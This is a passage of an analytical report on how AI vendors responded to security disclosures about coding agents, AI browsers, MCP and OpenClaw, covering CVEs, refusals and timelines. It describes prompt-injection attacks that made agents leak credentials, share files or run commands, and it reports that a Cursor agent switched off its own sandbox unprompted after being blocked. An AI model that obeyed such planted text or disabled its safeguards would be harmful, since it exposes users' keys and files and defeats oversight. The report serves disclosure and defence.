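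Users also might not notice an attack. After stealing the keys, an attacker could change the pull request's title back to something harmless, close the request and delete the agent's message, according to a copy of The Register's report posted on ThreatCluster.

### Whether practice had changed by August

In August 2026, the security company Novee presented more attacks on coding agents at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Novee attacked the vendors' own repositories, which ran the agents in their default configurations. One malicious issue was enough to start each attack. Anyone who had copied those defaults might have had the same weakness.

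The flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code let the researchers run programs on the machine doing the job, read any file and steal keys. Anthropic issued several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google rated the flaw in Gemini CLI 10.0, the highest possible score, and changed how the tool decides what to trust when no person is present, even though this would break some existing setups. Underhill gives no CVE number for Google's flaw.

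OpenAI's Codex had a different weakness. It takes instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, and an attacker could write to that file during one stage of a job to influence the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and told developers to treat the file as untrusted. Novee warned that other organisations with similar setups might still be vulnerable.

Anthropic therefore created a public record in August, which it had not done for Guan's finding. This may not be progress, because the flaws were different. Guan had shown that an agent would obey a stranger's text. Novee had traced its attacks to errors in the software around the model, which controls what the agent may run, and such errors fit the ordinary idea of a vulnerability more easily. Anthropic also had some experience with CVEs, because researchers had already found three flaws with CVEs in its Git MCP server, which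 connects AI agents to code repositories. The Next Web mentioned those flaws in April.

The August findings don't show whether Anthropic would now assign a CVE to another attack like Guan's. The company has since appointed Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, SecurityWeek reports, so its practice may still be developing. Novee's comparison did not include GitHub.

Google's response may have protected users better than an advisory would have, because a changed default reaches everyone who installs the new version. Users whose setup breaks as a result also learn that something has changed.

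### A rigged puzzle in six browsers

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack that the security company LayerX tried on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude's browser extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The result was the same for every product, which makes the vendors' responses easier to compare.

LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules did not apply, the page told it to open an address that led to the victim's private GitHub repository and copy the contents of a text box. All six agents tested copied login credentials from the repository and sent them to the attacker, and none flagged this as breaking its rules. The test used a harmless file in place of real credentials.

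OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, according to LayerX. Anthropic tried to, but its patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. Severity doesn't explain these differences well, because every agent had leaked the same kind of secret. Some products may have been harder to repair, but that doesn't explain why some vendors never replied.

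Even OpenAI's success was narrow. LayerX thought an attacker could persuade an agent to abandon its rules by other means, including an ordinary prompt injection. Blocking one puzzle does not by itself solve that problem. In August, another company, Zenity, showed that a link under a social media post could still hijack Atlas.

### How long browser makers took

Few of these accounts give all the dates needed to measure how quickly a vendor responded. The most useful come from Brave, a browser company that reported prompt injections in three competing products in 2025. Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* covers Comet and Fellou, and their *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* covers the third. The table adds a later flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature that lets people send tasks from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer.

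| Product | Report | Vendor's response | Publication | Days from report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 1 October 2025 | Not stated | 21 October 2025 | 20 |
| Fellou | 20 August 2025 | Not stated | 21 October 2025 | 62 |
| Opera Neon | 14 October 2025 | Fixed on 21 October | 23 October 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Dispatch | 14 May 2026 | Accepted; feature to be retired | 4 November 2026 | 174 |

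Brave's three attacks were similar. In Comet, the assistant followed instructions in nearly invisible text in a screenshot the user had taken. In Fellou, asking the assistant to visit a malicious page was enough to trigger the attack. Opera Neon followed instructions in hidden text when the user asked about a page, and Brave used this flaw to extract the user's email address from an Opera account.

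Opera was fastest, although it first closed the report as "Not Applicable" after three days. Three days later it said the closure was accidental and asked Brave to delay publication, and by the next day it had deployed a fix that Brave confirmed. Opera reopened the report the day before Brave published the other two findings. The prospect of publicity may have helped, but Brave's account doesn't prove it. Opera then described the flaw publicly. Neon was still in early access, so the fix probably affected few people.

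Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity, said the next day that it intended to publish, and did so 20 days after the report. CERT/CC usually waits 45 days. Users learned of the danger sooner, but Brave does not record a fix for either Comet or Fellou, so the attack may still have worked when they did. They could at least stop using the assistant on untrusted pages.

Dispatch shows what can go wrong with the opposite choice. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes how an extension that controlled the claude.ai website could send commands through Dispatch to the user's computer, or to another computer signed in to the same account. He sent four prompts and had the extension click the "Allow" buttons itself. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, another message sent in the user's name reassured it. The package opened the calculator, which proved that an attacker could run programs.

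Anthropic accepted the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman wrote that the flaw would remain exploitable until then. He also said that two related features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack. People who switch from Dispatch to either one may therefore be no safer.

A long delay matters more when victims can't see an attack. In another attack on Claude's Chrome extension, LayerX changed what Claude saw on the page so that sensitive material no longer looked sensitive. According to CyberScoop, an attacker could also tell the agent to delete emails and other traces. As with Copilot, the lack of reported attacks is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred.

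#### When the first repair fails

The date of the first patch can be misleading because the patch may not fully fix the flaw, as Zenity's attacks on Comet show. Zenity first published these attacks on 3 March 2026, and at Black Hat in August it extended them to Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. After Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, Zenity got around the fix twice, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

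In one demonstration, a calendar invitation made Comet hand over a victim's entire vault in 1Password, a password manager. In another, an email made Claude share the victim's Google Drive with the attacker, even when the user had chosen the mode that asks before acting.

Zenity says that some vendors patched the flaw quickly while others treated the behaviour as intended. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports the same division. Neither account names the companies on each side, so users of the five products can't tell from them whether their vendor fixed the flaw or refused to. Atlas users would soon lose the product either way, because OpenAI had scheduled it to shut down on 9 August.

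### Why the responses differed

Severity explains some of the payments, since Google and Perplexity paid the most for Weizman's extension attack and their products exposed the most. Severity is much less useful for explaining which flaws received a public CVE record. The Edge flaw scored only 4.2 but received $5,000 and a CVE, while Anthropic scored Guan's finding at 9.4, paid $100 and published no CVE. Organisations may score flaws differently, and the Chrome flaw was scored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA rather than Google, but a gap as wide as that between 4.2 and 9.4 is difficult to attribute to scoring.

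Vendors may have stayed silent partly because they could fix flaws on their own servers. OpenAI, for example, generally assigns no CVEs to such flaws. But the attack on the five assistants also exploited the part of them that runs in the browser, and Google and Microsoft released new browser versions to stop it. The explanation is even weaker for Guan's attacks on Claude Code Security Review and Gemini CLI Action, because projects could keep running old versions of those tools.

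Automatic updates may also make a vendor see little need to send people an advisory, though Chrome and Edge update automatically and their flaws still received CVEs. Automatic updates can be slow to arrive. Most AI browsers use Chromium, the open-source code on which Google builds Chrome, and their makers have to pass on its security fixes. Many run versions that are weeks or months behind, according to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). Someone who has installed every update from such a browser's maker could still lack a fix that Chrome users have had for weeks.

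Google and Microsoft have assigned CVEs to browser flaws for years and have staff who do it routinely. But when Guan used prompt injection to attack their coding agents, Google published no CVE or advisory for Gemini CLI Action, and Microsoft's GitHub published neither for Copilot Agent. Their handling of browser flaws therefore doesn't show that they are more open than the newer companies in general.

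The kind of flaw therefore seems to matter as much as the company. Weizman's extension crossed a boundary between extensions and the browser that browser makers have long defended. Novee's attack on Claude Code let a stranger run programs, which vendors have always treated as serious. Guan's attack used text the agent was supposed to read, and all three vendors handled it without a public record. This fits the finding by Piao and colleagues that vendors more readily accept flaws that they describe by their effect on security.

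But the kind of flaw can't be the whole explanation, because Weizman's attacks on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome crossed much the same boundary and received no CVEs. Plausibly, a flaw gets a public record when it looks familiar and the team responsible for the product already has a routine for publishing such flaws. A handful of cases can't confirm this, but it suggests that the newer browser makers could improve disclosure by adopting an established routine, without first settling whether prompt injection is a vulnerability.

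The cases do not support a ranking of vendors. Perplexity closed LayerX's report but paid Weizman $7,000. Opera publicly described Brave's finding within nine days, and less than a year later it paid $900 for a flaw that received no CVE. A vendor's response may depend on which employee reads the report, how clearly the finder writes it and whether publication is near.

Public findings can also influence companies that never received the report. OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations when it released Atlas, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a summary on Sahib's own website. If so, Atlas's first users benefited from Brave's discovery of flaws in another company's browser.

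### Who supplies the evidence

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies that found the flaws, which have their own commercial interests. Brave publicised flaws in competing browsers while preparing to add an agent to its own. Forever Security offers product demonstrations on the same page as its research. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding the week of its Black Hat presentation and invited readers of its write-up to book a demonstration.

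Security companies' commercial interest is more likely to affect the emphasis of their findings than the accuracy. A company that invented a flaw in Chrome would soon be caught, and several vendors paid for these reports or changed their products because of them. But a security company gains attention when an attack sounds severe and the vendor careless, and it gains customers if readers conclude that vendors can't solve the problem alone. Zenity may well be right when it says of its attacks that "this is not a bug we can patch away", but it also sells an alternative to patching.

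Guan quotes the vendors' replies and gives the report numbers, so his account is easier to check than LayerX's summary of six vendors. A company that LayerX describes as silent may have replied late or fixed the problem without saying so. Mascellino asked the vendors for comment individually but published no answers with the story.

Chrome and Edge have published CVEs, so outsiders don't have to rely only on Forever Security's account. Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic may have repaired their products just as quickly, but without a public record from them, outsiders can't confirm it.

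## Reports refused as expected behaviour

A vendor can accept every fact in a report and still refuse it by saying the product works as intended. More testing can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same result. They disagree about whether the vendor, the developers who build on its software, or the user who clicked "allow" should have prevented the harm.

Two disputes from 2026 show how these refusals work. One is about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other software, and the other is about the web browsers built into coding assistants. Both mainly affect software developers, though consumer assistants use some of the same technology.

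### What the Model Context Protocol does by design

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives assistants a common way to connect to tools, databases and online services. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and in December 2025 donated it to the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source projects. OpenAI, Google and most major coding tools have adopted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Anthropic still maintains the official development kits, the ready-made code developers use to add MCP to their products.

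Suppose someone wants an assistant to search the notes on their computer. They install a small program that can do this, called an MCP server, and add the command that starts it, such as "python myapp.py", to a configuration file. The assistant's MCP software runs the command, and the two programs exchange text through standard input and output. Developers call this local link a STDIO connection.

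The MCP software runs whatever command is in the entry. If the command starts a server, the assistant gets a connection to it. If the command deletes a folder instead, the software returns an error, but only after the folder has been deleted. This is reasonably safe while the computer's owner writes the entries and chooses the servers with care, but dangerous if a product builds the entry from text that a stranger supplied.

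### What OX Security found

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX Security, which sells software security tools, came across the problem in GPT Researcher, a research assistant that let developers set up their own STDIO connections. OX Security worked on the problem from November 2025 and published its findings in April 2026. By then, according to its report *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, it had made more than 30 private reports about affected products and had run its own commands on six live services.

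Strangers could reach the command in several ways. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who opened its page, so an attacker could submit a connection entry without logging in and take over the server. Letta AI, a platform for agents with long-term memory, did not offer STDIO connections on its website, but its servers still accepted them. OX Security altered an outgoing request and ran commands on Letta's machines.

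The agent in Windsurf, a coding tool, could edit the MCP configuration file. If a user copied a prompt from a malicious website, the site could give Windsurf a hidden instruction to add an entry to that file, and Windsurf then ran the new command without the user's approval.

OX listed CVEs for ten products. The table groups them by the attacker's way in.

| Way in | Products | Status in April 2026 |
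|---|---|---|
| The product's web interface, without logging in | Agent Zero, Fay Framework, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | Reported |
| The product's interface | GPT Researcher | Reported |
| An ordinary account | LiteLLM, Bisheng | Patched |
| An altered request that switches the connection type | DocsGPT | Patched |
| Prompt injection | Windsurf | Reported |
| A way around the list of permitted commands | Upsonic | Warning |

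None of the ten entries is for MCP itself. Bisheng and Jaaz have the same CVE number in OX's list, so either one number is a misprint or the list has only nine distinct CVEs. OX listed no patch for any of the four products that attackers could enter without logging in. Their makers may have been slow to answer. LangFlow's maintainers took 66 days to acknowledge the flaw that OX reported on 11 January.

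#### How many people the design exposed

OX put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but its announcement did not explain how it calculated these totals. OX found 915 LangFlow installations on Shodan, a search engine for publicly reachable devices, and the 7,000 may come from similar searches. The 200,000 is presumably an extrapolation, since it far exceeds the number of servers OX counted as public.

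OX Security was also inconsistent about what it had counted. Its *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* calls all 200,000 "exposed servers" and gives 50 million downloads in the text but more than 150 million in the title. Tom's Hardware repeated the 200,000 figure in its headline.

The download figure is even less useful as a count of people at risk, because automated systems can download the same package many times a day. Many programs that include MCP also run only commands their developers fixed in advance, which is the safe way to use it.

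### Anthropic's reply and the proposed fixes

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the development kits. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX, Anthropic considers the way STDIO starts programs a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. Anthropic did not object when OX said it would publish. This account comes from one party to the dispute, and Anthropic may have given fuller reasons than OX reported.

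OX had suggested four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists:

- Start only servers described in a manifest, a file of declared details, instead of running any command text.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before they use commands whose contents can vary.
- Require marketplaces for MCP servers to demand manifests signed by a verified developer.

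A developer of agent software argued in the comments under the Tom's Hardware article that no change to the kits could solve the problem. An attacker who controls both the command and the program it starts can put malicious code in the program and run it with a permitted command.

OX's own research supports the developer's objection to blocking or permitting particular commands. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past these checks in one step with npx, a permitted program that runs software packages and has an option to run any command passed to it. Many MCP servers start through npx, so a list of permitted commands would have to include it to keep them working, and would then stop few attackers.

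This objection doesn't apply to the "dangerous mode" switch, because its main purpose is to warn developers. In OX's example, a developer has to write "allow_unsafe_command_execution=True" in the code. LangFlow's developers would have had to write that before letting visitors to a web page supply a command. Some developers would have written it without thinking about it, but others would have realised what they were allowing.

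### Five coding assistants with built-in browsers

Many coding assistants include a small browser so the developer and the agent can view a web page they are building. In October 2026 Forever Security, whose work on browser extensions appeared in the previous section, published flaws in five of these browsers. Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that an ordinary browser follows three rules: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write in the address bar. Each of the five products broke one of these rules.

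The refused reports concerned local files. In the attack, a developer downloads a project that looks like a financial report, then asks the assistant to set it up. Following the project's instructions, the assistant offers a link to a web page (an HTML file) stored in the project. One click opens the page, which silently reads files from all over the disk and sends them to the attacker.

To prevent this, Anthropic's Claude Desktop app and Microsoft's VS Code editor limited a local page to its project folder. But the limit did not apply to web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start. OpenAI's Codex had no folder limit.

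The attack collected login keys and access tokens on Forever's own machine. Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) adds that an attacker could take session data from installed browsers in the same way, which might give access to any account where the user was already signed in.

| Product | What a page could do | Reported | Vendor's response | Status at publication, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Read any file | 23 July | Refused | Probably fixed on 17 August |
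| Codex | Read any file | 27 July | No reply to Forever | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Read any file | 10 September | Refused | Not fixed |
| Cursor | Run a program after one press of Enter | 10 September | No reply to Forever | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Fixed before Forever reported it | Found the flaw independently | Fixed on 13 October |

Anthropic and Microsoft both based their refusals on Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that OpenAI did not reply to Forever but told The Register that it knew of the problem and was working on a fix. He found no fix in the release notes for the 28 and 29 October versions of VS Code and Codex.

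### Whether Anthropic refused a flaw it had already accepted

The day after Forever reported a flaw in Claude Desktop, another company, Noma Security, filed a report that Anthropic accepted. Cornelißen describes the two reports as the same. If they were, Noma's earlier dealings with Anthropic partly explain the different outcomes, which otherwise look almost random.

Blanco (2026) reports in *SneakPeek* that Noma first wrote to Anthropic on 4 July. The coding part of Claude Desktop automatically displayed any HTML file that Claude read or edited. It blocked scripts in files smaller than 256 kilobytes but loaded larger files by another route, which let scripts run and access other files on the computer. A developer who asked Claude to look at a large test report could therefore have their keys stolen without clicking anything.

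On 9 July Anthropic rated this flaw 8.7 out of 10 and released a first fix. Noma got around that fix with a web worker, the method Forever also used. Anthropic released the final fix on 17 August.

Noma's report of 24 July was therefore probably a follow-up to one that Anthropic had already accepted. The weakness appears to be the same one Forever reported, except that Noma's file opened by itself and Forever's needed a click. That difference could justify a lower severity score for Forever's report, but hardly a refusal.

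The timeline also makes the refusal harder to defend. By 23 July Anthropic had known for almost three weeks that a page in a project could read files elsewhere on the disk, and had rated the problem serious. Calling Forever's report a duplicate would have been more natural than citing the trust prompt. The person who reviewed it may not have known about Noma's report.

The August fix was for the web-worker route, so it probably stopped Forever's attack too. Neither company has confirmed this, as Cornelißen points out.

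### The case for refusing

Vendors need to state where their responsibility ends. A command-line program will delete a folder if its user enters the command to do so, and nobody calls that a vulnerability. If vendors had to accept every report in which a user chose to run something harmful, their reviewers would have less time for attacks that users can't avoid.

The trust prompt is a reasonable security boundary. Developers who trust a software project usually run its build and test scripts with their own permissions, so a malicious script could read their keys directly. On this view, a web page that reads the same keys gives the attacker nothing new, and fixing the page would protect hardly anyone.

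This reasoning is strongest in the case of a report about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The security company Armadin found that an attacker could take full control inside Cowork's Windows virtual machine and remove its limits on internet access. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be running code on the computer. Such an attacker can usually read the user's files without Cowork. Armadin's method might help the attacker hide from security software, but that is a much smaller gain.

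MCP's defenders can add that the purpose of a STDIO connection is to start programs, so an assistant that could not run a command could not start a local tool. Someone who wrote a small server for their own use might need a verified identity to run it if signed manifests were compulsory. Any restriction would also affect products that other companies have already built. Google accepted some breakage when it changed Gemini CLI's defaults in August, but Gemini CLI is Google's own product.

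A public record could also mislead people. A CVE for MCP itself might trigger a warning about every program that includes the kit, even those that only run fixed commands. Administrators who receive many irrelevant warnings may start to ignore them.

### Why a trust prompt may not be enough

These arguments depend on users understanding what they are agreeing to. Weizman told Zorz that refusing to trust a project makes the assistant unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He had no figures, but Yan's experiment, in which people approved many requests they had reason to refuse, suggests that he is at least partly right. The prompt also concerns the project folder, but the files at risk were outside it. A developer could inspect every document in the folder, find nothing secret, and still lose their keys.

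The products' own design also counts against the refusals. Microsoft and Anthropic had limited local pages to the project folder, even in projects the user had trusted. That limit would have had no purpose if trusting a folder was supposed to give its pages access to the whole disk. The web worker bypassed a protection the vendors had built, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a vulnerability. This argument doesn't apply to Codex, which had no such limit, but OpenAI was the only one of the three vendors to tell the press it was working on a fix.

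Some people who trust a project only want to read it, not run its scripts. The page may be an attacker's only way to reach them, and the link comes from the assistant, which they have more reason to trust than a stranger's instructions.

Cursor's flaw shows that other safeguards can be weaker than users think. A web page hid a command behind a button labelled "Start setup", and Cursor's agent asked the developer to approve the command. Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, blocked it at first. The agent then switched off the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. This worked with some language models but not others.

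The main objection to Anthropic's position on MCP is that one decision affects everyone who builds on the kits. OX counted more than 200 affected open-source projects. If each of 200 teams had a 90% chance of checking its commands correctly, about 20 projects would remain open to attack. Flowise's developers knew about the risk and still left a gap. Users of these products did not choose MCP and may never have heard of it, so they are in much the same position as Anderson's bank customers, who lost money because of security decisions that others had made.

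Built-in browsers are also spreading beyond programming tools. Anthropic added one to Claude Cowork in August 2026 (Voorhees, 2026, *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*). Nobody has reported the same flaw there, but many people who use an assistant for office work would not know that a web page can start a background script, let alone what that script might read.

### A test for refusals

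Three questions help to judge whether "expected behaviour" is a fair answer.

The case for refusing a report as expected behaviour is strong if attackers must already have the power the flaw would give them, and weak if a stranger can start the attack with a web page, an email or a shared project. What the attacker gains also matters. The flaw in Muse's Mac app, for example, gave a program on the computer access to online accounts and a linked phone.

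A vendor's warning counts if it came before the user agreed and described the actual consequence. "Pages in this project can read every file on your computer" would meet that standard, but "Do you trust this folder?" does not because it doesn't tell the user what could happen.

When a vendor refuses a report as expected behaviour, one question is whether a safer default existed that would have kept the product's main purpose intact. The best evidence is a fix the vendor later released, or a competitor's product that already works more safely.

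| | Who can trigger it | What the user was told | Safer default | Strength of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP development kits | Whoever controls the command, which includes strangers in some products | OX found no warning in the code for developers | A "dangerous mode" switch | Mixed |
| VS Code's browser | A stranger whose project the user trusts and whose link they click | A question about the folder | Apply the existing folder limit to web workers | Weak |
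| Claude Desktop's browser | The same | The same | Anthropic's repair in August | Very weak |
| Claude Cowork on Windows | A program already running on the computer | Not central here | Stricter checks inside the virtual machine | Strong |

Anthropic had good reason to refuse the request to restrict commands in MCP, since OX had shown how easily an attacker gets around such restrictions. Its refusal to add a warning switch is harder to justify. The switch would have inconvenienced developers who use changing commands on purpose, but Anthropic could have introduced it gradually, with a notice first and a requirement later.

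The makers of products such as LangFlow can't rely on Anthropic's defence, because a web form that lets anonymous visitors run commands on a server fails all three questions. The CVEs for individual products were therefore justified even if Anthropic was right about the kits.

Vendors are not always consistent about what they count as expected behaviour. Anthropic accepted Weizman's report about Claude Dispatch but kept related features that, by design, let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. Weizman argues that being signed in to a website does not prove that the user authorised a command. Anyone who reports a similar attack on those features can reasonably ask why Anthropic should treat it differently.

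### What users learn after a refusal

A vendor that refuses a report has no fix to announce and, by its own reasoning, nothing to warn people about. The public then depends on the finder to disclose the flaw. Forever published its VS Code finding 49 days after reporting it to Microsoft, and its Codex finding after 94 days without a reply from OpenAI. Both waits were longer than CERT/CC's usual 45-day disclosure deadline, and the second also exceeded Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

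But a refusal can also make publication easier, because it is awkward for a vendor to call a behaviour normal and then ask the finder to keep it secret. Anthropic did not try to stop OX from publishing, and news sites soon covered the story. Developers may well have heard more about the MCP dispute than about many flaws that vendors accepted and quietly fixed.

However, publicity does not create a record that security software can check. After Anthropic's refusal, OX sought CVEs for individual products, which gave administrators using LiteLLM or Windsurf a record to look up. These CVEs did not help users of affected products that OX had not examined, and makers of new products can repeat the mistake.

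Because the VS Code flaw is now public, the CVE Program could have a number assigned to it without Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft could argue that the trust prompt documents the behaviour. The finder could reply that few users would expect a page to escape a limit Microsoft had built.

Some vendors respond by changing the documentation, as Anthropic partly did after Guan's report. New users may benefit, but people who have already set up the tool have little reason to read its help page again.

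Even when a vendor accepts a report, it may not publish a record of the flaw. Anthropic rated Noma's finding 8.7, but Blanco found no CVE for it in mid-October, two months after the final repair. Cornelißen found no mention of the repair in Claude Desktop's public release notes. Cursor fixed its flaw without publishing an advisory or saying which version contained the fix. The clearest harm from a refusal in these cases is therefore that the flaw goes unrepaired, since even users of repaired products received little or no notice.

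Users of an unrepaired product most need advice on how to protect themselves. Forever described its attacks in detail but made no specific recommendations, so Cornelißen worked out his own. He advised developers to inspect a stranger's project before asking an assistant to set it up, and to avoid opening the project's local pages in the built-in browser of Codex or VS Code. An ordinary browser restricts such pages much more tightly.

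## What public advisory records show

Cursor fixed its built-in browser without publishing an advisory, while the makers of OpenClaw published 535 in under four months. OpenClaw is a free personal agent whose code is public. People run it on their own computers or rented servers and instruct it through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web and use any account its owner connects. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot in November 2025, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, and renamed it OpenClaw a few days later.

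Anthropic keeps the other public record, a list of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Both records include far more than most vendors publish, but they are easy to misread.

### What OpenClaw allowed by default

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, receives messages, holds the settings and passes on commands, so whoever controls it controls the agent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that the security ratings company SecurityScorecard claimed OpenClaw "out of the box" opened its control page to every network, and so to the public internet unless the user restricted it.

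The code contradicts this for an ordinary installation. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a check of version 2026.2.6-3, found that the gateway listened only on "loopback", an address that other computers can't reach, and refused to start on a wider network without a password or token. The analysis refers to OpenClaw's documentation as "our" documentation, so it is probably not neutral, but it cites the lines of code. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study from the end of January by Censys, an outside company, describes the same default. OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026), a manual page from 12 January, already mentions a block on wider access without authentication.

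SecurityScorecard was right about the default setting only for Docker, which runs software in a container, a closed-off environment with its own loopback address. A gateway listening only on that address would be out of reach even for a browser on the same computer, so OpenClaw's setup script for Docker opens the gateway to the local network. A home router usually blocks strangers from reaching it, but a rented server may not.

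OpenClaw was less cautious about what the agent could do. Its security policy listed the sandbox as off by default, so commands ran directly on the user's computer. Accounts conflict on whether OpenClaw asked for approval by default. The security company depthfirst reported in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), published on 1 February, that OpenClaw asked before running dangerous commands. In undated documentation, apparently from later, OpenClaw describes the default as no prompts and calls it "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". If that order is right, the project loosened this setting while it was tightening others.

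OpenClaw's current network access settings are stricter. Its *Network exposure* describes a gateway that requires authentication even on loopback and creates a token during setup. Its *Security* describes the project's defaults as "conservative" and names containers as a deliberate exception.

### How many copies were on the internet

The loopback default did not keep OpenClaw off the public internet. MITRE (2026) records that a researcher had found hundreds of exposed control pages by 25 January. Much larger scans followed. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes one by the security company Bitsight, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's first figures. The first and last counts in the table use data from Censys, which scans the whole internet, and the last comes from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw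 Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

| Scan | How it recognised OpenClaw | Date in 2026 | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Titles of control pages | 31 January | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | Daily probes of the port OpenClaw normally uses | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 in total |
| SecurityScorecard | Page icons, certificates and domain names | Published 9 February | 40,214, on 28,663 addresses |
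| Censys data, CyberDesserts' query | Software fingerprint on four ports | 31 March | 63,070 |

These scans measured different things. Censys searched in January for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it probably missed pages that already had the new name. Bitsight counted every copy it saw over 13 days, including any that were online for only one day. Modat, another security company, looked for devices that announced themselves through a network discovery protocol. It found 1,487, only a fraction of which had a public control page.

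The scans don't show whether exposure rose or fell between January and March. CyberDesserts concluded that it had fallen by about 53% from a SecurityScorecard peak of 135,000 in February, but that figure compares counts from two companies with different methods. Censys' own counts nearly tripled from January to March, although its query also changed.

Most of the reachable OpenClaw copies that Censys saw required a token for access, but Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. The project now rejects blank tokens, and its audit tool warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

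Estimates of the share of OpenClaw copies that were vulnerable differ even within one company. Infosecurity Magazine reported SecurityScorecard's figure as 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The company updated its count every 15 minutes and may have used more than one definition of "vulnerable".

Cruz explains that so many people ended up exposed because of how they made their assistant reachable from anywhere. They rented a cheap server and either chose the wider network setting or put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. A reverse proxy accepts requests from the internet and passes them on locally, which can make a stranger's request look like it came from a program on the same machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes one such flaw, in which a messaging component skipped its password check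 for any request that appeared local.

Some of this exposure therefore came from users' choices, and some may have come from the Docker default. The published figures don't separate the two, so they can't show how much exposure a different default would have prevented.

### What the project's security policy leaves out

In February, OpenClaw told people reporting security flaws that the project was "a labor of love" with no bug bounty and no budget for paid reports. It asked them to include fixes with their reports if they could. The policy listed exposure to the public internet, use that the documentation advises against, and prompt injection as out of scope.

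In another version of OpenClaw's policy, the last exclusion is narrower and covers only attacks that use prompt injection without getting past a permission rule, a login or the sandbox. This resembles 0DIN's test for AI apps, which depends on what an attacker can make the software do. But the narrower wording makes less difference when the sandbox is off and commands need no approval, because an injected instruction then has few barriers to get past.

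The policy is based on each gateway having one trusted owner. Anyone the owner lets in can use the agent's powers, so a report that one invited person can read another's chats describes how the system is designed to work. This is a coherent position for a personal agent, and the project states it openly. OpenClaw's *docs*, a change to the same policy, also includes a plain instruction not to put the control page on the internet.

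The policy affects what the public record contains. Prompt injection was among the most common techniques in MITRE's investigations of OpenClaw, and tens of thousands of copies were reachable from the internet. Neither problem produces an advisory by itself, so someone who judged OpenClaw only by its advisories would miss two of the main ways its users could be harmed.

### One flaw from report to notice

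CVE-2026-25253 shows why a safe network default was not enough to protect OpenClaw users. The owner of an OpenClaw agent manages it through a web page. A link to that page could include a gateway address, and the page would connect to that address and send it the owner's token. An attacker could therefore get the token if the owner clicked a crafted link just once. Muse's Mac app had a similar fault in September, when it could send a token to an address that another program had changed.

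An attacker still needed a way to reach a gateway on loopback. Mav Levin of depthfirst discovered that the gateway accepted connections from any website open in the owner's browser. A malicious page could therefore connect through the browser, log in with the stolen token, turn off the approval prompts, move commands out of the container and run a program. The sandbox and prompts could not stop someone who held the owner's token. Levin told The Hacker News (2026) that they were meant to contain a misled model, though users might expect them to limit such an attack.

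| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late January | depthfirst finds and reports the flaw, which someone else also reports |
| 30 January | OpenClaw releases a fix that asks the user before connecting to a new gateway |
| 1 February | depthfirst publishes the full method |
| 2 February | The advisory enters GitHub's public database, with a CVSS score of 8.8 |
| 4 February | The University of Toronto warns its users |

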